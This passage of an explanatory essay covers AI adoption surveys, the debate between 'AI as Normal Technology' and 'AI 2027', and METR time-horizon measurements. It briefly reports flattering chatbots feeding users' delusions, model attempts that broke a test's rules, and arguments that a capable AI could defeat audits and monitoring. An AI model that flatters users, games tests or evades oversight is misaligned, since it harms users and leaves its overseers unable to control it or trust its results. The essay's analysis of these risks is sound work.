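All these surveys don't count AI that people don't think of as AI. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than use chatbots, and that another 10% weren't sure whether they did. For that 10%, AI has already become unnoticeable in Weiser's sense, though they never decided to adopt it.

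Payment is a stricter measure of adoption than use, and far fewer people pay for AI than use it. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users had a paid subscription.

### Firms and other countries

Surveys of firms produce both the lowest and the highest figures for AI adoption. Allen compares two from late 2025. The Census Bureau's business survey found that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI, while a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had.

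Both can be right because employers vary so much in size. A hypothetical town has 99 cafés with five staff each and one hospital with 1,000. Only the hospital uses AI, and only a third of its staff do. Then 1% of the town's employers have adopted AI, 67% of its workers work for one that has, and 22% of its workers use it. American employment is also concentrated in large firms, though less so than in this town. About 57% of firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of the total and employ 56% of workers.

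The wording of survey questions also affects reported AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function. Reported use in manufacturing more than doubled when the question changed.

Bick and colleagues extended their worker survey to six European countries in January and February 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *Mind the Gap*, 2026). The share of workers using AI for their jobs was 43% in the United States, 36% in Britain and 26% in Italy, with the other countries in between. The gap in hours was wider, with Americans spending 5.2% of their working time using AI, about double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. A separate survey of 157,000 European firms found that more than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and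 Sweden used some form of AI, compared with less than 10% in Greece, Poland and Romania. Richer countries were generally ahead, as they had been with computers and the internet, and since 2023 the leaders have tended to extend their lead.

Whether America leads depends on who is surveyed. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) notes that surveys of firms put Europe ahead, and its title attributes this to the way researchers ask the question. Global figures are rougher. Microsoft estimated that about one person in six worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025, when roughly three in four were online.

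### Deployment is not diffusion

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. It cites ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the popular chart of this comparison may be the most misleading evidence for rapid adoption. It compares ChatGPT with Instagram, Facebook and Twitter, which offer little until your friends join, and with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first, and Netflix, which charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. The chart also stops after two months, when ChatGPT had mostly attracted curious people who had seen it in the news. A year later, by their reckoning, it had only doubled to 200 million users.

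The slowdown shown in the chart didn't last. OpenAI was reporting more than 300 million weekly users by December 2024, and according to Pew, the share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 23% in 2024 to 44% in 2026.

Their broader objection is that deployment differs from diffusion. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Their best example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI added such models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They make a similar point about medicine. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis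 in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The figure for reasoning models seems to be for free users. Altman posted in August 2025 that daily use of these models had been below 1% among free users and 7% among ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Within days of GPT-5's release, the shares had risen to 7% and 24%. GPT-5 switched to reasoning automatically, whereas before, people had to pick the right model from a menu. So some of what looked like slow diffusion was due to a badly designed menu. OpenAI could fix that by itself, but most barriers to diffusion are harder to remove.

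The data from 2026 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor on intensity. Dividing AI's share of working hours by the share of workers who use it gives a rough idea of how much each user relies on it:

share of a user's hours = share of all work hours ÷ share of workers using AI

The FRED Blog gives the share of hours as 4.1% in the second half of 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026.

- In late 2024, 4.1 divided by 31 to 33 gives 12 to 13%.
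- In the second quarter of 2026, 6.3 divided by 45.2 gives 14%.
- In August 2026, 5.3 divided by 40.5 gives 13%.

The average user spent about five hours of a 40-hour week with AI in both 2024 and 2026. Nearly all the growth in AI-assisted work came from new users. The time users thought they saved stayed near 5% of their working hours, or about two hours a week.

Use is also widespread but shallow, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which summarises answers from nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. But among individual tasks, such as preparing a research report, fewer than 3% were done with AI's help by at least half of the people who did them.

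AI use could be deeper than it looks. Newcomers probably use AI less than experienced users do, so a flat average could hide experienced users who rely on it more each year. The same research found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. Also, the top answer to the question about time saved is "more than four hours" a week, so a programmer who saves 20 hours counts the same as one who saves five.

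The third is that hours are a poor measure of how much people use AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. A person who spends ten minutes giving an agent instructions and then leaves it to work all afternoon adds only ten minutes to the total. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates the shift to agents from the beginning of 2026 and reports that people who aren't software developers are the fastest-growing group using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If agents become common, the share of hours spent with AI could fall while people's dependence on it grows, and the August figures can't show whether this has begun.

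### What existing devices speed up

A family that wanted the internet in 1996 had to buy a computer and a modem, but ChatGPT ran on devices that people already owned. The basic version was free, and using it took no more skill than sending a text message. Bick and colleagues suggest that this low cost explains why AI spread faster than earlier technologies, and why individuals adopted it before their employers did.

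Narayanan and Kapoor agree that removing this delay has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but think it makes diffusion feel much faster than it is. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet years before they could afford it, and often tried it first at work or at a friend's house. Connections were slow and there were few websites, so they learned gradually. With AI, people can use a new capability on the day they hear about it, and have to decide at once whether to bother. Narayanan and Kapoor say people usually decide not to.

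Owning a phone doesn't help users find out what AI is good for in their own work, which seems to take months of trial and error. Experience explains much more of why some workers use AI for more tasks than others in similar jobs than age, education and sex do, which explain little. Skills gained at work also seem to carry over, since workers whose jobs suit AI are more likely to use it at home.

Then organisations and rules have to change, which no individual can do alone. Researchers who rated jobs by what AI could do predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but only 17% did. Bick and colleagues point to the sensitive records these secretaries handle. A hospital would have to settle who may see those records, and who is responsible for a mistake, before a better model made much difference. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century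 technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Most factory owners were similarly slow to rebuild their factories around the electric motor.

### What Americans think of AI

People are using AI more, but their opinion of it has not improved. When Pew surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive one, and 31% expected equal amounts of both. They were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, with 31% expecting harm and 23% expecting benefit. Some 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% too slowly. Most also expected AI to put their personal information at risk.

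These are forecasts, and the public has no special skill at predicting a technology's effects over 20 years. People's answers about chatbots they have already used are more favourable. Three in ten adults said chatbots made them more productive, while 5% said less productive. On creativity, 21% said chatbots helped and 11% said they hurt. Few reported an effect on their relationships, with 6% saying chatbots made them better and 7% worse. People can find a tool useful and still wish it were spreading more slowly.

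Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to be making people less worried about it either. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) shows that 31% of adults under 30 use a chatbot every day, compared with 7% of those aged 65 or over. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 or over.

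## The dispute over AI as a normal technology, 2025 and 2026

Two accounts of where AI is heading happened to come out within two weeks of each other in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, described month by month how AI might take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, predicted that AI's large effects on the economy and society would take decades.

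The effects of electricity and the internet were delayed while people rebuilt factories, wrote rules and learned new habits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be delayed for the same reasons. AI 2027 predicts that AI will become good enough to do much of the rebuilding itself, which would make the history of those earlier technologies a less useful guide.

### Four stages from laboratory to society

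Narayanan and Kapoor adapted the theory of diffusion that Rogers popularized, dividing the path from a new method to a changed society into four stages. The table follows the slides from Narayanan's World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
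| Innovation (making products) | An AI code editor | Studies of whether the product helps people | Capable systems are not yet reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

AI researchers can limit invention by overlooking important ideas. They neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades, and might be overlooking something equally important now. But Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this limit less than on the others, and say their argument holds even if research on methods becomes arbitrarily fast.

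The limit on innovation matters more. GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but exam questions differ from the work lawyers do. AI systems usually have to become reliable through practice in the real world, which can be slow. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve by a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more places and collect more data, but they have taken more than two decades because they can't be allowed to learn by crashing.

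A slow stage near the end of the process can also hold back the beginning. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, explains that each round of invention needs lessons from people using the last one. The comparison with electricity and the slow rebuilding of factories applies mostly to the final stage.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of danger slowing adoption is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes hospital records software, found the tool accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals the tool missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor had also reviewed about 50 kinds of software that help make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

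The sepsis tool is an awkward example of slow adoption, however, because hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when outside researchers published those results in 2021. It shows that a model that does well in the laboratory can do badly on the ward, but also that a cautious profession can adopt a risky product before anyone has properly checked it.

### Slow effects, even from fast progress

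GPT-5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and some of them became more open to the idea of AI as a normal technology. The following month, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that these people might have misunderstood the idea. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's effects to be slow even if capability kept rising rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough was a reason to change one's mind about their view.

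They also stressed that a "normal" technology can have unpredictable effects. Few people had foreseen how common AI companions would become, or that flattering chatbots might feed some users' delusions. Widely expected harms, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, had not materialised. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 fits this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor called it eerily accurate about the technology, but he later conceded that his predictions about society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

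Their core claim is that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to shape the result. They admit that this is almost a tautology to readers who already think this way. But the claim leaves a gap, because an AI company can deploy a new system inside its own laboratory without waiting for customers.

### The case for an abnormal technology

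Alexander and his AI 2027 coauthors focused on this gap in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply. They think that sometime between about 2027 and 2035, AI will become good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. Each generation of systems would help build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. They expect the usual barriers to adoption to hardly slow AI companies, which face little regulation and are unusually skilled at using AI.

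The reply names governments and armed forces as two other groups whose adoption matters most. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI every day or several times a week, and in 2025 the American Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor had left military AI out of their essay because it needed a separate analysis. This is a large omission, since fear of a rival's army is one of the most likely reasons a government would abandon caution.

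Alexander and his AI 2027 co-authors argue that the boldest users set the pace of adoption even in cautious professions. A hospital buys a sepsis tool after long meetings and staff training, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking anyone. Alexander, a doctor himself, reports that he and his colleagues often do this, though surveys differ widely on how many doctors do. General systems spread through individual users as well as through institutions, because they can fit into existing work much as an assistant would.

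Their central claim is that a capable enough AI could also do the work that remains after part of a job is automated. With earlier technologies, and with AI so far, automating one part of a job has made another part the bottleneck, and people have moved to it. An electric motor could turn a lathe, but people still had to redesign the factory and retrain the foreman. A system that matched the best engineers and managers could do those things too, along with whatever became the next bottleneck. AI 2027 predicts that such systems will help retrofit factories and even influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

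They also doubt that learning from the real world must be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars took might only show that current AI learns little from each example. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that beginners seem to already have most of the skill, perhaps from balancing on two feet. If so, the comparison is weaker evidence of how fast a machine could learn.

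The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will never do much better than trained human teams at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance limits what anyone can achieve. The AI 2027 team replies that forecasters have beaten the previous best several times since the 1980s, and that someone writing in 1980 might have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. This is a good reason not to assume that the limit is today's human level, but it doesn't show that the limit is far higher. The team concedes in a footnote that for forecasting, the limit could be exactly today's human level.

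Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and restricted permissions. Spam filters, for example, have made email users safer from fraud, rather than limits on writing emails. The AI 2027 team agrees that such measures work for weaker systems, but says that using them against a much more capable AI that wanted to do harm would be like relying on a good password against a national intelligence agency.

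Their case is weakest at its first step, the claim that AI self-improvement will begin soon and go far. Most of the reply's other arguments depend on this claim, but for evidence it refers readers to separate forecasts.

### Limits outside the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI system. A system that redesigned its own software would still need permission to run a hospital, and it would still lack information that firms never recorded. In some fields, faster work may not help. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, the case may take just as long.

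They add that many of these limits should be external, so their view is partly a recommendation. Newman thinks the essay rests mostly on a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no quick route to systems general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is to keep people supervising AI even when removing them would be cheaper. If companies and governments chose otherwise, they could remove the external limits, and AI's effects could arrive quickly.

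### A new drug under both accounts

Clinical trials are an example of an external limit that might give way. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a familiar exchange. One person claims that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and another replies that AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years.

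Suppose that a hypothetical drug needs four years of discovery and laboratory work, seven years of trials in people and one year of review by a regulator. If AI makes the first part s times faster, the total is:

years to approval = 4/s + 7 + 1

- Without AI, s is 1 and the drug takes 12 years.
- If discovery becomes ten times faster, the drug takes 8.4 years.
- If discovery becomes instant, it still takes 8 years.

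Even perfect discovery would save only a third of the time. This is the simplest form of the normal-technology account. The original essay gives drug testing as an example of a hard limit, because society will not and should not allow unlimited experiments on people.

However, the calculation leaves out drugs that fail. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. If AI chose better candidates and two in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs, although each would take just as long to reach patients. AI 2027 would go further and expect AI to shorten the trials as well. If AI learned more from each patient, trials would need fewer patients, and a good enough simulation of the body might replace some trials. But testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years may require watching patients for five years, unless an earlier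 sign, such as a blood test, can stand in for the result.

The Covid-19 vaccines are a useful check on both accounts. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, drawing on years of earlier research. The American regulator authorised it that December. Nearly all of the eleven months went on testing and manufacturing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But testing a vaccine normally takes years. Governments had paid for production before the trial results, companies overlapped the stages of their trials, and infection was so common that the trials quickly recorded enough cases. Institutions greatly reduced the delays outside the laboratory when they wanted to. They did so without superintelligence, but in an emergency that would be hard to reproduce for every drug.

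Kapoor and colleagues therefore start their analysis with the bottleneck. They ask what obstacles there are to testing drugs by computer simulation, and how regulators might change their procedures to speed up trials.

### What would change their minds

The two camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk in November 2025. It defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and co-ordinate at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything they can do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until roughly the arrival of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if such a system were developed and deployed within a decade.

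Narayanan has named some earlier signs. In the 2025 conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked him about systems that learn mainly from games, code and simulations, where data is easy to get, and then do well at real tasks such as booking travel. According to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, he answered that substantial success of this kind, or truly convincing simulations, would be strong evidence against a speed limit. He and Kapoor also wrote in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

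The *AI 2027* team did not name an equivalent test in their reply, but their forecasts could be proved wrong. If AI still can't drive its own improvement in 2035, they will have been wrong at least about timing. They also give weight to benchmarks that imitate AI research, so high scores without a matching acceleration in research itself would be evidence against their forecasts. They have already moved their dates later. When *AI 2027* came out, the median estimates of Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint statement, they were 2030, 2035 and 2033.

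Both sides expect much the same in the short run. Members of both camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Both thought it possible that AI would beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't be trusted to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. An AI that passes difficult exams but fails at an errand is therefore poor evidence for either view, though people in both audiences often treat it as decisive.

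### AI as a social technology

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, want to move the argument away from superintelligence altogether. In *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), they compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also organise relations between people. If there was a singularity, the runaway change that science fiction expects from AI, they think it began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution.

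On this view, a large language model is a compressed summary of a vast amount of human writing, and its users are indirectly dealing with the people who wrote it. Older social technologies also depend on summaries. A price reduces everything about making a product to one number, and a census sorts people into a few categories. Large societies couldn't work without such simplifications, but each one leaves things out, often to somebody's advantage.

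Farrell and Shalizi expect fights over AI similar to those in the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants there sorted grain into grades so that people could buy it without inspecting it. Grain store owners then mixed just enough good grain into the poor grain for the whole lot to pass as a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked purely technical.

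Their argument bears most directly on the claim that AI could run organisations. Much of a bureaucracy's work is deciding between conflicting aims, which enthusiasts overlook when they imagine millions of AI agents carrying out a leader's order exactly. During the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to balance military needs against civilian ones, and there was no way to calculate how much of one was worth how much of the other. Junior officials also adjust orders to circumstances their superiors know nothing about.

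AI also would not stop officials from manipulating the information they give their superiors. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by economic growth figures, which gave those officials a reason to inflate the numbers. If the leaders start relying on reports written by AI, their subordinates can write documents to mislead the AI.

This is a better argument for external limits than the slowness of institutions. Some of what looks like red tape at a drug regulator is a compromise between people who want new treatments sooner and people who fear another medical disaster. More intelligence would not resolve that disagreement. However, a leader who doesn't care about the compromise could still quickly hand an agency's work to AI, though the results might be bad.

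Farrell and Shalizi are less convincing about future capability. They argue that statistical models trained to do well on average will do worse in rare cases, and that this will remain true of anything descended from today's AI. But human officials handle rare cases badly too, and how AI compares with them could change. Farrell and Shalizi say they aren't trying to predict the future, and offer only a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than their supporters hope or their critics fear.

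### Objections to the word "normal"

Some critics object to the name "normal technology" more than to the forecast. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a November 2026 talk on AI in education, the education technology writer Audrey Watters (2026) argues that calling AI normal makes it part of a story of inevitable progress, which people can only accept. She thinks predictions of doom and of abundance also tell people they have no choice. She cites the historian David Noble, who argued that the scientists and engineers behind American factory automation served the interests of companies and the military while presenting their work as neutral.

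Watters also asks why Narayanan and Kapoor, who published the book *AI Snake Oil* in 2024, were calling AI normal a year later. In her view AI still doesn't work as advertised, and she suggests that people may have got used to the industry's false claims. Her view is too sweeping for late 2026, when large numbers of people use AI for work and many say it helps them. The book had already distinguished AI that works from AI that can't.

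She is also unfair to the essay, as she partly concedes, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism and insist that people can decide how to use AI. Her point about the word "normal" is stronger. A school that regards AI as normal may discuss how to introduce it but never whether to, while the Old Order Amish asked both questions about the telephone.

Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title than "AI as Normal Technology", but that it would not have made clear what they were arguing against. Others dislike the word "normal" because they doubt that it fits AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI, a role it is hard to imagine an earlier technology filling.

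### What had changed by November 2026

In July 2026, the AI 2027 team called for an agreement between the major powers to avoid a race to superintelligence. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they wanted its development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the accompanying scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a deal that each can verify and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, so it doesn't mean that the team now expects slow progress. But it relies on governments being able to control the pace, which gives institutions a larger role than they had in the original argument about AI overcoming its own bottlenecks.

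Narayanan and Kapoor's position has changed more visibly. In 2025 they hardly discussed recursive self-improvement and thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it. By 2026 Anthropic was discussing it openly. Its *When AI builds itself* described coding agents that could write entire files and warned that full self-improvement might make AI harder to control. In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), and put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on its agenda. They take the possibility seriously but doubt most forecasts of it, partly because AI has improved much faster on tasks that are easy to check than on open-ended ones.

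Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capability will. They chart other views by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many AI executives are high on potential and low on bottlenecks. So are some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing capability down because they assume society couldn't resist it. People who want to protect existing professions and rules are low on potential and high on bottlenecks. STABL aims to take both seriously.

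The largest change from the 2025 essay to the 2026 article is the emphasis on reform. The essay said that keeping AI under control did not require drastic policy interventions, while the article says that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change" and a greater ability to withstand shocks. The essay used self-driving cars to show why safety concerns rightly slow a technology down, but the article uses them as an example of people resisting something that is already safer than a human driver.

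This programme is slightly at odds with the original forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's effects to take decades because institutions change slowly. If STABL helps institutions change faster, the effects should arrive sooner.

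## Whether AI capability follows an S-curve

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's social effects to lag behind its capability, but their disagreement with the AI 2027 team still depends partly on how capable AI will become. People who expect progress to level off often say that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. This is true of anything that needs finite resources, but it helps forecasters only if they have some idea where the ceiling is.

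Adoption can't exceed 100% of the population, but nobody can name a similar limit for capability. Today's best AI systems might be near the limit of current methods, or a thousandth of the way there.

Early measurements can't settle the matter either. Suppose that a hypothetical measure of capability starts at 1 and at first doubles every period. If it follows the logistic formula with a ceiling K, its level after n periods is:

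level = K / (1 + (K − 1) / 2^n)

| Periods | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 | 256 |
| 12 | 98 | 804 | 4,096 |

After three periods the columns differ by less than 7%, and measurements of AI are much less precise than that. The lower ceiling becomes obvious only around the seventh period, when the level has reached half of that ceiling.

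### METR's time horizon

Ordinary tests can't show a long trend in AI because models soon get almost everything right, and scores on the harder tests that follow aren't comparable with the old ones, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explained in May 2025. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, had just proposed a way round this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which judged the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The 170 tasks were mostly in software and took from a second to a day or more.

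For each AI model, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = h^β / (h^β + t^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster.

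METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, AI would be doing many month-long software tasks within five years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the estimates in the first six rows below.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
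| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to more than 270 hours |

The horizon has grown faster since 2024 than the original trend of doubling every seven months. When METR (2026) recalculated its figures in January with a larger set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. At that rate, the horizon grows about 17-fold in a year, compared with about threefold under the original trend.

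The latest values are hard to trust because METR has few tasks that the newest models fail. Its plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. The range for GPT-5.6 Sol instead depends on how to score attempts that broke the test's rules. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR (2026) considered neither figure a robust measurement. By then, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

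A model's time horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Someone who needed 80% success would have found the model much less useful than the 50% figure suggests.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's results from a new set of tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The weak results came from tasks that need judgment.

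### A forecast that progress would level off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, three University of Pennsylvania researchers saw an S-curve in METR's data on 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025 (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). Their best-fitting curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth was already slowing.

An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so doubling the horizon at that point gives a rough estimate of where this one levels off. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, as the LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The curve must have passed through about 100 minutes in early June, which puts its ceiling at roughly three and a half hours.

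Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling. METR published a figure of nearly five hours for it on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. GPT-5.2 then reached about six hours, and Opus 4.6 about twelve. Even the low end of METR's range for Opus 4.6, five hours, is well above the ceiling.

The S-curve had fitted the earlier data very well, missing by about five minutes on average, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured these misses in minutes, so an error of ten minutes counted the same for a model with a horizon of two hours as for one with a horizon of two seconds. The fit therefore depended mostly on the models released since late 2024, and very little on those from the five years before. METR had avoided S-curves because small differences in early data can lead to very different ceilings, as the table of ceilings shows.

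Forecasters who extrapolated the exponential underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she wrote that this forecast already seemed much too conservative (Cotra, 2026).

Ge and colleagues presented their curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a forecast to rely on, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They also had a second model, which has held up better than the first.

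### Stacked S-curves

The second model treats AI capability as the product of two technologies:

capability = base × (1 + g × reasoning)

The base is what a language model learns from its initial training on text, and reasoning is the later training that teaches it to work through problems step by step. Each follows its own S-curve, and g sets how much reasoning adds. Ge and colleagues estimated that the base passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. They also proved that a product of several S-curves keeps growing until the last one passes its inflection point, though more slowly as the others flatten. Only new breakthroughs could then keep growth exponential.

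The airspeed record is a good example of stacked S-curves. Propeller planes raised it from about 41 kilometres an hour in 1906 to 755 in 1939, but improved little after that. Fifty years later the fastest piston-engined propeller racer had reached only 850. By then jets had raised the record to 3,530, which an American SR-71 spy plane reached in July 1976. Someone who studied only propellers in 1939 would have correctly predicted a ceiling for them, but missed the more than fourfold rise in the overall record.

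A stack of S-curves can end if no one is willing to pay for the next one. The SR-71's speed record still stands, for example. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander, of the AI 2027 team, attributes this partly to a lack of economic and political will to build anything faster.

OpenAI's figures suggest that Ge and colleagues were right about the base, but only for a time. The company published a measure of how well its models predict unseen text after their initial training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a very large improvement by GPT-6.2. Some of this may be an artefact of the small sample of text OpenAI used.

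A separate test also shows that the base started improving again. It measures time horizons when a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. The test's designers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that the best such horizon would pass seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon in September 2026 at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so initial training had stalled well below any ceiling.

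It is too early to judge the other half of the model. If reasoning passed its inflection point in June 2026, the slowdown would have shown up in time horizons well above 16 hours, where METR's measurements were least reliable.

### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used four measures of capability: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, Epoch's own index of general capability, an index of mathematics tests, and a coding test called WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the earlier models and checked how well it predicted the results of those released over the next six months, so that a curve would not score well merely for matching the data used to fit it.

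Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the data best, one for models trained to reason and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This looks like a second S-curve starting on top of the first, as Ge and colleagues would expect, though several other accelerating curves predicted the data almost as well.

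WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and AI companies have not trained them much for those conditions. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

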